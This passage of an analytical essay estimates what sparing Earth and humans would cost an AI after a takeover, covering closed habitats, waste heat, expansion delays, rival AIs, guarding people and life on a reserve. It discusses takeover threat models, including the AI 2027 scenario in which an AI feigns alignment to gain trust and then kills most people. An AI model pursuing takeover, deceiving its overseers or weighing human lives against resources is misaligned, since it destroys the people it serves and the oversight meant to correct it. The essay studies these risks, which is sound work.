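If the AI left Australia to humans and used the rest of Earth, Australians would soon be breathing its exhaust, because winds carry air around a hemisphere in a few weeks and mix the two hemispheres in about a year. Air and ocean currents would also spread much of the AI's heat. They already carry about 5 × 10^15 watts from the tropics towards each pole, which is five times Freitas's limit for heat from all machines on Earth.

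*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* makes a similar point about people in remote places. An AI might have no reason to hunt them down, but they would still be exposed to the side effects of its industry, which, unlike a bomb blast, would not be confined to a fixed area.

A border could keep mines, bulldozers and local spills out of a reserve, but only a planet-wide limit on damage or a sealed space would keep out heat and bad air. Reserving part of Earth is therefore a way to divide the land after the AI has decided to protect the climate. It takes fewer resources than reserving the whole planet only because the AI can use the rest of the land.

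A smaller reserve would also hold fewer species. A common rule of thumb in ecology is that the number of species rises with roughly the fourth root of the area, so a tenth of the land would keep about 56 percent of species, and a hundredth about 32 percent. These figures are crude, and much would depend on which land the AI left. Reserves scattered across several continents would save many species that live on only one continent.

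### Biosphere 2

The best-known attempt to seal people inside a small ecosystem is Biosphere 2, a glass and steel building in the Arizona desert. Eight people lived in it from September 1991 to September 1993. *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) gives the airtight area as 1.27 hectares and the volume as 200,000 cubic metres. The building contained a rainforest, an ocean, a marsh, a savannah, a desert and a farm, with 30,000 tonnes of soil. Sunlight came through the glass, and an energy plant outside supplied electricity and hot and cold water.

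A sealed greenhouse would burst as its air warmed and expanded, so the builders added two chambers with flexible "lungs" that rose and fell to keep the pressure even. Less than 10 percent of the air leaked in a year, equivalent to the leakage through a single hole 19 millimetres wide. Oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air to about 14.4 percent in 475 days, a loss that a leakier building would have hidden, and the managers had to bring in more oxygen by truck.

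The builders had put too much organic matter in the soil. Microbes fed on it, using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the process. Much of the carbon dioxide reacted with bare concrete, which trapped its oxygen. But the concrete may also have saved the experiment, because by one estimate carbon dioxide would otherwise have reached about 22,000 parts per million over a single winter, some 50 times the level outdoors.

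According to Nelson, one of the eight residents of Biosphere 2, a small closed world is so sensitive because its air holds little carbon compared with its life and soil. Earth's living things hold about as much carbon as its air, but in Biosphere 2 they held 100 times as much as the air, and the soil held 5,000 times as much. Carbon dioxide could swing by 600 to 700 parts per million in a day. The crew tried to keep it down by pruning plants to make them regrow, storing the cuttings and shutting down the compost. Earth needs little such management because it has so much air and water relative to its life.

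Biosphere 2's farm covered 2,000 square metres and produced about 80 percent of the crew's food, according to Silverstone and Nelson's *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (1996). Crew members lost 10 to 20 percent of their weight, most of it in the first six months, and spent 45 percent of their working time growing and preparing food. Mites ruined potatoes and beans, and imported predators failed to control them. The glass and frame blocked more than half of the sunlight during two unusually cloudy winters. Of three wheat crops, one received three times as much light as another and yielded six times as much grain. Within a few years, 19 of the 25 vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects had died out.

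Biosphere 2 used about 1,600 square metres per person. At that rate, eight billion people would need 12.7 million square kilometres, or roughly 9 percent of Earth's land. The farm alone, enlarged to provide all the food, would take less than 2 percent. There is plenty of room, but such a closed habitat would need a competent manager and would probably lose most of the wildlife put into it.

### Closed habitats since 2014

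Chinese researchers have since kept people alive in far less space by growing crops under lamps and controlling conditions closely. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 370-day test in Beijing's Lunar Palace 1, in which two crews of four took turns. The system recycled all the oxygen and water they used and 98.2 percent of the materials they needed overall, though only 67 percent of the solid waste. It grew all their plant food, which made up most of their diet. The four people inside shared 160 square metres. At that density, eight billion people would need 320,000 square kilometres, about the area of Poland, and somewhat more to grow all their food.

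BUAA, the university that ran the test, calls it the longest and most completely closed experiment of its kind. Biosphere 2 ran for almost twice as long but needed extra oxygen. The margin for absorbing carbon dioxide can be narrow. In an earlier test in Lunar Palace 1, according to the *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, 69 square metres of plants could not absorb all the carbon dioxide from three men but could keep up with one man and two women.

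*Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems* (Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no country has yet demonstrated a completely closed system, and that waste recycling is the hardest part. It cites estimates that making one dependable would take four to eight years of operating experience. Habitats in space would also need heavy radiation shielding, which existing spacecraft lack.

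In its latest long test, NASA mainly studied how people cope with isolation, though the crew also grew some crops. The four volunteers left a 158-square-metre mock Mars base in Houston on October 31, 2026, after 378 days, according to The Straits Times' *Crew from NASA’s simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026). One of them described the year as "living in captivity of our own free will". Loggins (2026), in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, notes that the base had no windows and that the crew could not talk to their families in real time.

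These tests show that small groups can live in sealed rooms for a year or two, but nobody has raised a generation in one. Imperfect recycling would be a minor difficulty for an AI with mines and chemical plants because, unlike a crew on Mars, it could make up a shortfall of 2 percent.

### Food and light for eight billion people

At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 8 × 10^11 watts in food. If crops turn 1 percent of the light they receive into something people can eat, the light required is

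8 × 10^11 ÷ 0.01 = 8 × 10^13 watts.

That is four times humanity's present energy use, but only about a two-thousandth of the sunlight Earth intercepts. The 1 percent figure is reasonable for a well-run indoor farm. Biosphere 2's farm turned between 0.6 and 2 percent of the visible light into food, judging by the light levels Silverstone and Nelson measured over wheat and sweet potatoes. Outdoor fields usually do worse over a year because they lie bare for part of it.

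Lamps that turned half their electricity into light would need 1.6 × 10^14 watts, or about four parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output. Earth's normal sunlight is about a thousand times as much power. If fusion plants on Earth supplied the electricity at 40 percent efficiency, their heat would still be below Freitas's limit.

The habitats would also have to get rid of heat. If the air outside were at 100°C and people wanted 25°C inside, even an ideal cooling system would use a quarter of a watt for each watt of heat it removed, and a real one perhaps twice that. This would raise the power needed, but food and cooling would still take a trivial share of the power available to an AI with even a small part of a swarm.

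Edible bacteria might be a more efficient way to feed people than crops. Factories could grow them on hydrogen made with electricity, probably using at most a tenth of the power that lamps over a field would need. An AI that cared only about keeping human bodies alive would not need crops or forests.

### Living Earth, shelters or uploads

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also gives rough estimates for the options he ranks. Preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually have, and keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth or less. His figure for Earth comes mostly from the delay to the AI's expansion, so it isn't directly comparable with the light budget, which counts only power from the Sun.

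An AI would therefore keep a living Earth only if it wanted something that a shelter could not provide. For instance, it might care about what people want, since most people would object to losing the sky and the sea, or it might value other species for themselves. Keeping the whole planet instead of a shelter would take only a tiny share of the resources the AI could own. Slightly more than the minimum concern could therefore be enough to save the planet, provided the AI cared about something that a shelter could not preserve.

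The order could also be different at the start, because Earth is already habitable, while somebody would have to build shelters for eight billion people before the planet became unlivable. Biosphere 2 cost about $150 million, or $19 million per resident. At that price, housing everyone would cost about 1,500 times what the world produces in a year. An industry with 50 times today's output and energy use would be at Freitas's heat limit and would still need 30 years. Mass production would lower the price enormously, and Lunar Palace 1 used only a fortieth of Biosphere 2's floor space per person. Even so, an AI that meant to shelter everyone would have to limit its industry while it built the shelters, which is much of what sparing Earth would require.

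The AI could avoid that delay by sheltering fewer people. A few thousand would be enough to continue the species, and it could house them almost immediately. An AI that cared about humanity in general might accept this, but one that cared about existing people would not.

### Whether nature would survive without people

Nature would be less likely to recover after an AI takeover than after a nuclear war. Forests might well reclaim the cities after a war because nothing would be left to compete with them, but after a takeover the AI would still be there, competing for the same land and sunlight. This weakens the hope, held by some people who expect AI to kill everyone, that nature would at least recover. Humans already directly influence nearly 90 percent of plant growth on land, and an indifferent AI could expand much faster than humans have, too fast for plants and animals to adapt.

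An AI might attack people first because they, unlike trees, could switch it off or build a rival. But it would still need some reason to spare the trees once its factories spread. An AI that wanted only modest industry might leave much of the wild alone by default. An AI that valued nature but not people might also spare the wild, perhaps because it had absorbed the affection for wild places in human writing. Christiano's argument that an AI might have weak concern for humans applies to forests too. But an AI that acquired a slight preference for forests from human writing would probably also acquire some concern for humans, since that writing is mostly about people.

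Sceptics also doubt that an AI could use most of the planet. Earth is largely iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and machines might run out of rarer elements long before they had used up the rest. Life has had billions of years to spread and still uses only a tiny fraction of Earth's carbon. This is a fair objection to the idea that an AI would soon take the whole planet apart. Forests would still be at risk, because they occupy the surface and would die of heat or darkness while nearly all of the rock was still in place.

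A more hopeful comparison is the rise of oxygen more than two billion years ago, when microbes filled the air with a gas that was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. Organisms that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts. Microbes would probably also survive a takeover, or anything else short of the planet's destruction, because some live kilometres underground and a few can grow at 122°C. But people who hope that nature will outlive us are usually thinking of larger life, such as whales and forests.

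Wild ecosystems have a better chance of surviving if people do too. Humans with even a small share of the AI's resources could protect wild land, or restore some of it from seeds and stored cells, if the planet were still livable or the AI gave them room elsewhere.

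## What sparing Earth would cost the AI

Once an AI had spread to other galaxies, preserving life on Earth would take almost none of its resources. The AI would make most of the sacrifice much earlier, while nearly all its factories were still on Earth. The size of that sacrifice depends mainly on how much the AI minds waiting and whether it has a rival. Figures without a source are rough original estimates.

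### Sunlight and matter

The AI would give up a small part of the Sun's output by leaving Earth its sunlight. The loss would range from 4.5 parts in 10 billion, Yudkowsky's figure in the MIRI essay, to 14 parts in a million if the AI left a simple gap in the swarm. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that between 10^21 and 10^23 stars are within reach. An AI that settled them all would give up at most one in 10^21 of them by leaving humans the entire Sun.

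Matter is scarcer at first. Earth holds about half the rocky material of the inner solar system, and Venus holds most of the rest. The outer planets and the Sun hold far more matter, but extracting it takes more energy. The energy figures in this table don't include moving the material to a new orbit.

| Source | Mass (Earth = 1) | Energy to lift one kilogram away |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | under 10^5 joules |
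| Mercury | 0.055 | 5 × 10^6 joules |
| Earth | 1 | 4 × 10^7 joules |
| Uranus and Neptune | 32 | about 2 × 10^8 joules |
| The Sun's elements heavier than helium | about 5,000 | about 10^13 joules |

The Sun's figure is so high because these elements make up only about 1.5 percent of its gas, so the AI would have to lift about 65 kilograms of gas to get one kilogram of them. If it could do that on a large scale, Earth's share would fall from half of the convenient material to about one five-thousandth of the available material.

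Taking Earth apart completely would need about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, the Sun's whole output for a week. The work would take roughly 20,000 years, however, because the planet would have to shed the waste heat, assuming a surface temperature of 2,000 K and half the energy going into lifting material. An AI in a hurry would therefore get little from Earth's interior. It wouldn't need that material for solar collectors either, since the asteroid belt has more than 30 times the mass of a complete swarm of very light collectors.

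The AI might want Earth's matter for computers. The essay *on eating the sun* predicts that at least half of the Sun will become machines within 10,000 years, because the physical limit on how much a computer can calculate and store rises with its mass. If the AI could also build computers out of hydrogen, Earth would add only three millionths to the matter available from the Sun.

A reader of Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research applied the same reasoning to human bodies. He assumed that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10^35 operations a second, and that a person needs 100 times her own weight in supplies and surroundings. Keeping one person alive for one second would then mean giving up 10^39 operations, or about three billion years of work for all existing computers. He thought this ruled out keeping people in their bodies. But the number is so large only because he assumed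 such a powerful computer. Eight billion people, with the supplies and surroundings he allowed them, would take up about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass, and the AI could build the same computer from any other rock.

### How long the AI would have to wait

Delay is the larger drawback for the AI. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive would slow the AI by "more like a month than a year". He finds views like MIRI's implausible, but thought they would imply a delay of only hours or days. In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

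Greenblatt gave more specific estimates when readers pressed him. The AI could grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on, which would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would probably delay it by less than a year, and he gave three years as an upper figure. He thought scanning everyone's brain before they died would delay the AI about as long as shelters would. Leaving Earth intact may therefore delay the AI about ten times as long as sheltering people, while uploading people instead of sheltering them may save it little time.

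Neither man showed a calculation. A simple model suggests what the delay depends on. Suppose the AI's industry on the ground reaches the heat cap at size G, when its industry in space has reached size S, and both double in time T. The AI then has to wait for the industry in space to catch up, which takes about

T × log₂(G/S).

If industry doubles every month and industry in space is half as large as industry on the ground, sparing Earth delays the AI by one month. If industry in space is only a thousandth as large, the delay is ten months, or ten years if industry doubles once a year. The AI could shorten the delay by starting early in space. One of Greenblatt's readers doubted that it would be so simple, because a swarm that starts from the Moon and Mercury instead of Earth has delays that are harder to avoid.

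### From months to galaxies

By Ord's calculation, nothing that leaves now can get to a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, and the expansion of space shrinks this limit by about one light-year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so a delay of t years loses a share of roughly

3t / (16.5 × 10^9)

of the reachable universe. That comes to about one part in 5 billion a year, or three of some 20 billion galaxies.

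| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 part in a trillion | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 part in 1.8 billion | 10 |
| 5.5 years | 1 part in a billion | 17 |

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone, which thus corresponds to a delay of between two days and five and a half years. Greenblatt's claim that the loss is under a billionth holds even for a three-year delay, though not by much.

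Ord finds that a delay loses nearly the same percentage of reachable galaxies at any ship speed from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light, although slower ships could reach fewer galaxies to begin with. Stars also burn fuel during the delay. A star like the Sun uses about one part in 10 billion of its fuel each year, so counting the lost starlight might increase the loss by about half. Ord's figures assume the standard model of cosmology, which he warns could be wrong. If the expansion of space stopped accelerating, a short delay might not put any galaxies out of reach.

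He also points out that a civilization should be willing to wait a year if that made its ships faster by one part in 5 billion. A patient AI might want years of research before launching anything, and it would then lose even less from a slower start to its industry than the table suggests.

Sparing the Sun as well could delay the AI longer. One critic of *on eating the sun* guessed that the delay would be at most a few years, because a swarm too thin to notice from Earth could still send probes to dismantle other stars. This seems right if the probes are light, since a swarm that caught 1 percent of the Sun's output could launch them all within 25 days. With the 500-tonne payloads that Armstrong and Sandberg also considered, the launches would take between 75,000 and 1.1 million years. The average probe would leave halfway through that period, so the loss would be between 0.0007 and 0.01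 percent. The AI could avoid most of this loss by building full swarms around nearby stars and launching from there. The nearest is 4.25 light-years away, so the delay might be a decade or two.

### A tiny share or billions of stars

A billionth of the reachable universe is still about 17 galaxies. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* reports that about 160 billion stars become unreachable each year, consistent with the low end of Ord's range. A month's delay would therefore put about 13 billion stars out of the AI's reach, or 1.7 for every person alive.

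This undermines one of the examples in which weak concern seemed sufficient, the AI that values everyone's survival as much as eight million stars. It would give up the solar system to keep people alive. But about 300,000 stars pass out of reach every minute, so it would accept a delay of only about 26 minutes. To wait a month, it would have to care about each person about 1,700 times as much.

Another reader illustrated the general point with a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. She buys only peaches and doesn't set aside 1 percent of her budget for apples. Greenblatt replied, in the comments on the Redwood Research essay, that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would spend a billionth of its resources on people however rich it became. He thought that even fairly utilitarian humans would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader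 thought this kind of caring was plausible for humans but a poor fit for AIs trained to maximise a reward, and someone else doubted that a superintelligence would be so insensitive to scale.

Greenblatt makes the stronger case about people, who often set aside a small part of their income for something without asking what else it could buy. Nobody knows whether an AI would do the same. If it added up value star by star, it would be no more willing to spare Earth just because doing so took only a billionth of its resources.

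Greenblatt became somewhat less hopeful after these exchanges. He gave about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough in their own right to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. At Ord's rate, a delay of six or seven months would use up a ten-billionth. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity, from about 25 percent to 35.

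### Impatient AIs

These prices assume that the AI doesn't mind when it gets its results. Suppose instead that it has a discount rate of 10 percent a year, so that a result a year from now is worth 1/1.1 of the same result today. Putting everything off by a month then costs it

1 − 1.1^(−1/12) ≈ 0.8 percent

of everything it values. That is about 500 million times as much as the month costs a patient AI. It is also eight times the thousandth that Greenblatt counts as a large motive, so even an AI with what he would call strong concern might not wait.

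A much lower discount rate would still matter. For a month's delay to reduce the value of a result by less than a billionth, the rate has to be below about one part in 80 million a year. An AI with that rate would value a result 58 million years away half as much as the same result now. An AI with no time preference could meet this condition, but one with a slight human-like preference for earlier results would miss it by a wide margin.

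An AI might also have reasons other than impatience to hurry. If each month on Earth carried a one-in-a-million risk that something would destroy the AI before it could spread, waiting a month would reduce what it expected to get by a millionth. An AI that wanted to build as much as possible by a fixed date would build half as much if it stopped for a month while its industry was doubling monthly.

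An AI that discounts the future steeply gains less from a takeover, since much of the value may have faded by the time it wins. Greenblatt expects such AIs to be more willing to accept deals, which is an advantage for humans. But a 10 percent discount rate also makes other galaxies worthless to an AI, because even light takes 2.5 million years to reach the nearest large one. The AI would want what it could get from the solar system, including Earth, in the next few decades.

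### Two AIs in a race

Suppose two AIs of equal size share the solar system, and each doubles in size every month. If neither stops growing until everything is claimed, each ends up with half. If one stops growing for a month to spare Earth, it is half the size of the other from then on, and it ends up with a third.

More generally, an AI that waits for time d while its rival doubles every T ends up with a share of

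1 / (1 + 2^(d/T)).

If the AIs double every month, the one that waits ends up with 49.4 percent after a delay of a day, 46 percent after a week, and 11 percent after three months. If they double only once a year, it still ends up with 48.6 percent after waiting a month. The calculation assumes that neither AI attacks the other and that each keeps what it claims, which favors the one that falls behind.

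Together the two AIs lose nothing in this race, because each takes whatever the other gives up. If both waited a month, each would still get half of everything except the one 66-billionth that had moved out of reach. An AI with some concern for people could therefore persuade an indifferent rival to wait too by giving it slightly more than the tiny amount it would lose. The main difficulty is making sure that neither AI cheats.

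Competing AIs would have a strong incentive to turn everything into machines as fast as possible. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, the race would be over before most of the construction began, and the winner would give up very little by sparing Earth. *on eating the sun* expects a unified power to be more careful about steps that are hard to reverse than competing powers would be, but it expects such a power to use up the Sun anyway.

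The next table compares the cost of one month's delay under these assumptions.

| The AI's aim or situation | Cost of waiting one month |
|---|---|
| Wants as much of the reachable universe as possible, at any time | 1 part in 66 billion |
| The same, but risks destruction at one in a million a month | 1 part in a million |
| Discounts the future at 10 percent a year | 0.8 percent |
| Races an equal rival that doubles monthly and doesn't wait | A third of what it would have had |
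| Wants to build the most by a fixed date, while doubling monthly | Half |

The length of the delay would hardly matter to an AI that wanted Earth in particular. Christiano mentions one that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre. Such an AI would give up nearly everything it wanted by sparing Earth, however many other planets it had.

### Guarding people

An AI that spared people would have to stop them from building a rival. Rough numbers can test Soares's view that killing them would be easier than watching them, and Shulman's reply that several superintelligent police for each person would take few resources. (Shulman added that the police could also run the habitat and its equipment.)

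If each person had ten guards, each running on 20 watts (about what a human brain uses), the guards would need 1.6 × 10^12 watts in total. That is twice the power human bodies use and less than a tenth of humanity's present energy use. At a kilowatt each, the guards would need 8 × 10^13 watts, which is four times present energy use but only about two parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output. Shulman is right about an AI with even a small swarm. Soares's point is stronger in the first months, when inefficient guards could take up much of the AI's power.

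The AI could lose more from the risk that its guards fail than from the resources it spends on guarding. For a patient AI, a one-in-a-billion chance that people would ruin everything is as bad as five and a half years of delay. The AI would have to get that risk below 1 in 66 billion to make it less bad than one month's delay. Christiano thinks it could get the risk well below one in a billion using almost no resources. The danger would also fall sharply once the AI had settled other stars, since people on Earth could no longer destroy all of it. Killing everyone is also risky, because the attempt might fail or leave survivors with nothing to lose.

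Sparing people is less worthwhile for the AI before it has secured its power. Levin thinks that disempowering people without killing them would probably be harder for an AI than exterminating them. Greenblatt is less sure, because mass killing could provoke a stronger response from the survivors, and an AI that gained control gradually might have little use for it.

### The cost of deciding

Some people object that an AI would lose more by working out how much sunlight to spare for humans than that sunlight is worth. Including people in its plans would also make every later calculation harder, much as two linked pendulums are harder to predict than one.

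The first part of this objection is weak for an AI with a swarm of solar collectors, because a trillionth of the Sun's output is 19 times humanity's present energy use and could power a great deal of thought. The second part applies more to an AI that tried to improve human lives than to one that stayed away from Earth, which could treat the planet as a region its machines must not enter. Even then, every collector in a large swarm might have to avoid blocking Earth's sunlight or heating the planet.

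An AI may have less attention to spare than computing power. Greenblatt, in the essay for Redwood Research, thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would never get around to acting on its slight wish to keep people alive. Levin doubts that a rogue AI would measure its losses in galaxies. He imagines one whose physics experiment upends its whole understanding of the world and makes it determined to kill everyone, even if it loses a great deal by doing so.

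The AI would also have little time to decide. If its industry on Earth doubled every month, everyone would be dead within a year of the industry's heat becoming noticeable, so the AI would have to consider its slight wish to spare people before then.

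## How people would live on a reserve

Few people have written about daily life on a reserve, but we can infer some of it from what the AI would need to prevent. People who could build another superintelligence or overheat the planet would be a problem even for an AI that wished them well, so it would probably restrict computing, space travel, weapons and energy use. Apart from the energy limit, which comes from physics, these restrictions are guesses about what a sensible keeper would do. Figures without a source are standard values or rough estimates made for this report.

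### Survivors of a takeover

Most of the first residents would probably have lived through a disaster. Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research imply that, on average, about a third of people would die even if humanity survived. An AI that first won everyone's trust might kill hardly anyone, while one that started a pandemic might leave scattered groups with no working industry. Soldiers, officials and AI researchers might be especially likely to die, because they would be best able to resist.

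Greenblatt also thinks an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a transitional period. Those allies could end up running the reserve.

People could mostly stay where they were if the reserve was the whole Earth. If it was only Australia, the AI would have to move nearly everyone, and eight billion people would share a mostly dry continent at a density of about 1,000 per square kilometre, nearly that of Bangladesh. Closed habitats could be even more crowded.

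### Computers and research

The AI would above all want to stop people from building a rival, which was one of Soares's reasons for expecting an indifferent AI to kill everyone. Some humans also want to stop people from building superintelligence, and their plans show how much surveillance that would take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of Soares at MIRI, contains a draft treaty for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China.

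The draft bans training any AI model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requires approval above 10^22. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips would take about four years to reach the 10^24 limit if they ran nonstop at half their top speed. People could keep using existing AI models.

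Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because better training methods let people do more with the same hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small, so inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as machines. His 28 possible measures include paid informants, sting operations, lie detectors, auditors who work full time inside companies, and AI systems that read all of a company's code. He thinks tens of thousands of people would be worth watching. He informally estimates that making the research a crime would cut it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level.

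A government that wanted to gain a few decades might accept that, but an AI that wanted to keep the risk of a rival below one in a billion would not. Training methods would keep improving for as long as anyone was free to work on them, and eventually an ordinary laptop might be enough to train a rival. The AI would then have to keep human technology primitive or watch everyone. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares described a humanity "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level", which he thought unlikely. Shulman replied that an AI could avoid both restrictions because it could easily spare the resources to guard each person.

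The AI could also make all the computers itself. Only a few companies can produce the most advanced chips, so it could close their plants and hand out chips that ran only approved programs. Scher's measures include locked chips like these. People might then have better phones and medical scanners than they do now, but no computer they fully controlled.

Most people might never notice surveillance on this scale. Scher suggests that an AI could read a company's code and tell inspectors only about violations. A superintelligence could monitor private conversations in the same way. Under a treaty, Scher would have an international judge approve searches, but on a reserve nobody could overrule the AI about whom to search or what counted as forbidden research.

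### Rockets, weapons and self-copying machines

People who left Earth could build computers out of the guards' sight. They could also do a lot of damage, since a kilogram of metal that hits a solar collector at 10 kilometres per second releases as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. In a crowded swarm of collectors, the fragments might start a chain of collisions. An AI could ban human launches, or let people travel only as passengers on its own ships. If the reserve was the whole solar system, people could move between planets, but the AI would have to guard many more places and control who left for other stars.

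The AI could relax this rule once it had settled other stars and had less to fear from people. But an AI with only a slight interest in people might never bother to change rules that no longer served a purpose.

The AI would presumably take the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads early, while they could still destroy its data centres, and keep a close watch on biology laboratories. Later, human weapons would mainly threaten other humans. An AI that wanted humanity to survive, or expected aliens to reward it for keeping humans alive, would still have a reason to ban anything that could kill everyone. It might not bother to stop smaller wars, because rifles and artillery don't endanger a superintelligence or the human species.

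Factories that copy themselves would probably be off limits too, because whoever owned one could soon have enough industry to overheat Earth or challenge the AI.

### An energy allowance of 150 kilowatts

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Suppose the AI lets human industry add 1 percent to that as waste heat, and that eight billion people share the allowance equally. Each person gets

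0.01 × 1.2 × 10^17 ÷ (8 × 10^9) = 150,000 watts,

or 150 kilowatts. World energy use was 1.8 × 10^5 terawatt-hours in 2022, the figure Balbi and Lingam use, which comes to about 2.6 kilowatts per person. The allowance is nearly 60 times that, and about 17 times what an average American uses. It would be enough to keep everyone on a long-haul airliner for about half of every day. Growing all of a person's food under lamps would take about 20 kilowatts of it. If people on a reserve were poor, it would not be because physics required it.

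Freitas arrived at a similar number in 1999. His limit of 10^15 watts for the whole planet would give ten billion people 100 kilowatts each, though he thought it debatable whether that would be enough for all the uses people might find for tiny robots.

| Limit on heat | Population | Allowance per person | Compared with today's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 8 billion | 150 kW | 58 times |
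| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 80 billion | 15 kW | 6 times |
| Freitas's higher limit | 10 billion | 100 kW | 39 times |
| Freitas's stricter limit (10^13 watts) | 10 billion | 1 kW | 0.4 times |

With feedbacks, an extra 1 percent of heat could warm the planet by perhaps 2 K, so a careful AI might set the limit lower or shade the planet slightly. Heat from its own machines on Earth would also count towards the limit. If they produced 98 percent of the permitted heat, each person would have 3 kilowatts left, about what people have today.

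The limit applies to heat, so how much energy people could use would depend on its source. Fusion plants that were 40 percent efficient would produce 60 kilowatts of electricity from 150 kilowatts of heat. Balbi and Lingam note that wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no direct heat, so people could use those on top of the allowance.

People could not use all 150 kilowatts each at home. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, that would release 1,500 watts of heat per square metre, more than the midday Sun delivers. Balbi and Lingam point out that waste heat already noticeably warms some large, dense cities. People would have to spread out, or put the machines that use the most power at sea or in deserts.

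Humanity would eventually need to cap its energy use on Earth even without an AI in control. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilization whose energy use grows by 1 percent a year makes its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Human energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800. At that rate, people on a reserve would take roughly 200 years to reach the 1 percent cap, so the first few generations would hardly notice it.

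### Left alone or looked after

An AI might enforce these rules and otherwise ignore people, leaving them with whatever had survived the takeover. The rules could also make recovery harder. If the AI closed the chip plants and supplied no replacement chips, most computers would wear out within a decade or two, and much of the equipment in hospitals and power grids would stop working. People could fall back on older technology, since the 1950s had antibiotics, refrigerators and airliners with hardly any computers. But billions of people now depend on supply chains that computers manage, and many could die during the transition. Survivors could also damage the reserve by burning the remaining fossil fuels, unless the AI stopped them.

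A ban on rockets would leave people defenceless against asteroids. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Asteroids a kilometre wide hit Earth about once every half a million years, and ones like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit about once every 100 million. The danger is slight over a few centuries but serious for a reserve meant to last a billion years. An AI that took away people's rockets would have to protect them itself if it wanted the reserve to last. That should be easy for an AI that was already moving asteroids to build collectors.

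Other help would also take little effort. Shulman's guards could double as the staff of what he called a human "retirement home". Medicine is largely knowledge, which the AI could easily copy, although it might hand out finished drugs instead of teaching people biology they could use to make weapons. People would live longer but depend on the AI for their drugs.

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several other forecasters, gives a concrete picture of such a life. In one of its two endings, humans are obsolete by late 2029. Most people live on a luxurious basic income or pretend to do their old jobs, and politicians still appear to lead. Unhappy people can post complaints online, but most prefer to be entertained. AI has cured most diseases and ended poverty.

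This lasts only a few months. In early 2030 the AI's factories run out of room and start filling the land around people. By the middle of the year the AI finds people too much in the way and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival", so a reserve could hold people whom the AI had killed and restored. Data centres and laboratories cover the Earth's surface. Engineered creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, sit in offices among them, reading displays and approving of everything.

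In the fictional story, the AI treats people generously because it wants their trust until it is sure of winning, and they mistake this for alignment. Residents of a real reserve would have the same trouble telling whether an AI that kept them well supplied meant them well or was only waiting until it no longer needed their trust. The corgi-like creatures illustrate a different risk, that an AI which liked only certain human traits would breed people for those traits until they had few others.

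### What people could decide for themselves

An AI whose only aims were to keep people alive and harmless would have little reason to interfere with their languages, religions, marriages or schools. People could write most of their own laws and choose their own rulers. They could also decide how to divide the energy allowance, and a few people might take most of it even if the average were 150 kilowatts per person.

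People on a reserve could probably have as many children as they liked, at least at first, because a larger population would only reduce each person's share. If the AI cured ageing and every other cause of death, and births stayed at today's 130 million or so a year, the population would rise by eight billion about every 60 years. It would take roughly 3,500 years for each person's energy allowance to fall to today's average use, but people would run short of room before then.

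The AI is less certain to care about those children. The weak concern Christiano describes is for people who already exist. If an AI wanted only those people to survive and let them age normally, it would have no reason to maintain the reserve after the last of them died, about 115 years later. If it cared about their wishes, it would probably keep the reserve going, because most people want their grandchildren to live.

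People could not decide what happened to the other planets, whether to leave, or whether the AI should replace itself with something that cared less about them. Their laws could not change the AI's rules about computers or protect a laboratory it wanted closed. The AI might leave everyday enforcement to human governments, as colonial empires often ruled through local chiefs and princes. Rulers backed by a superintelligence would be very hard to remove, even if it didn't care how they treated everyone else.

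### The sky and the seasons

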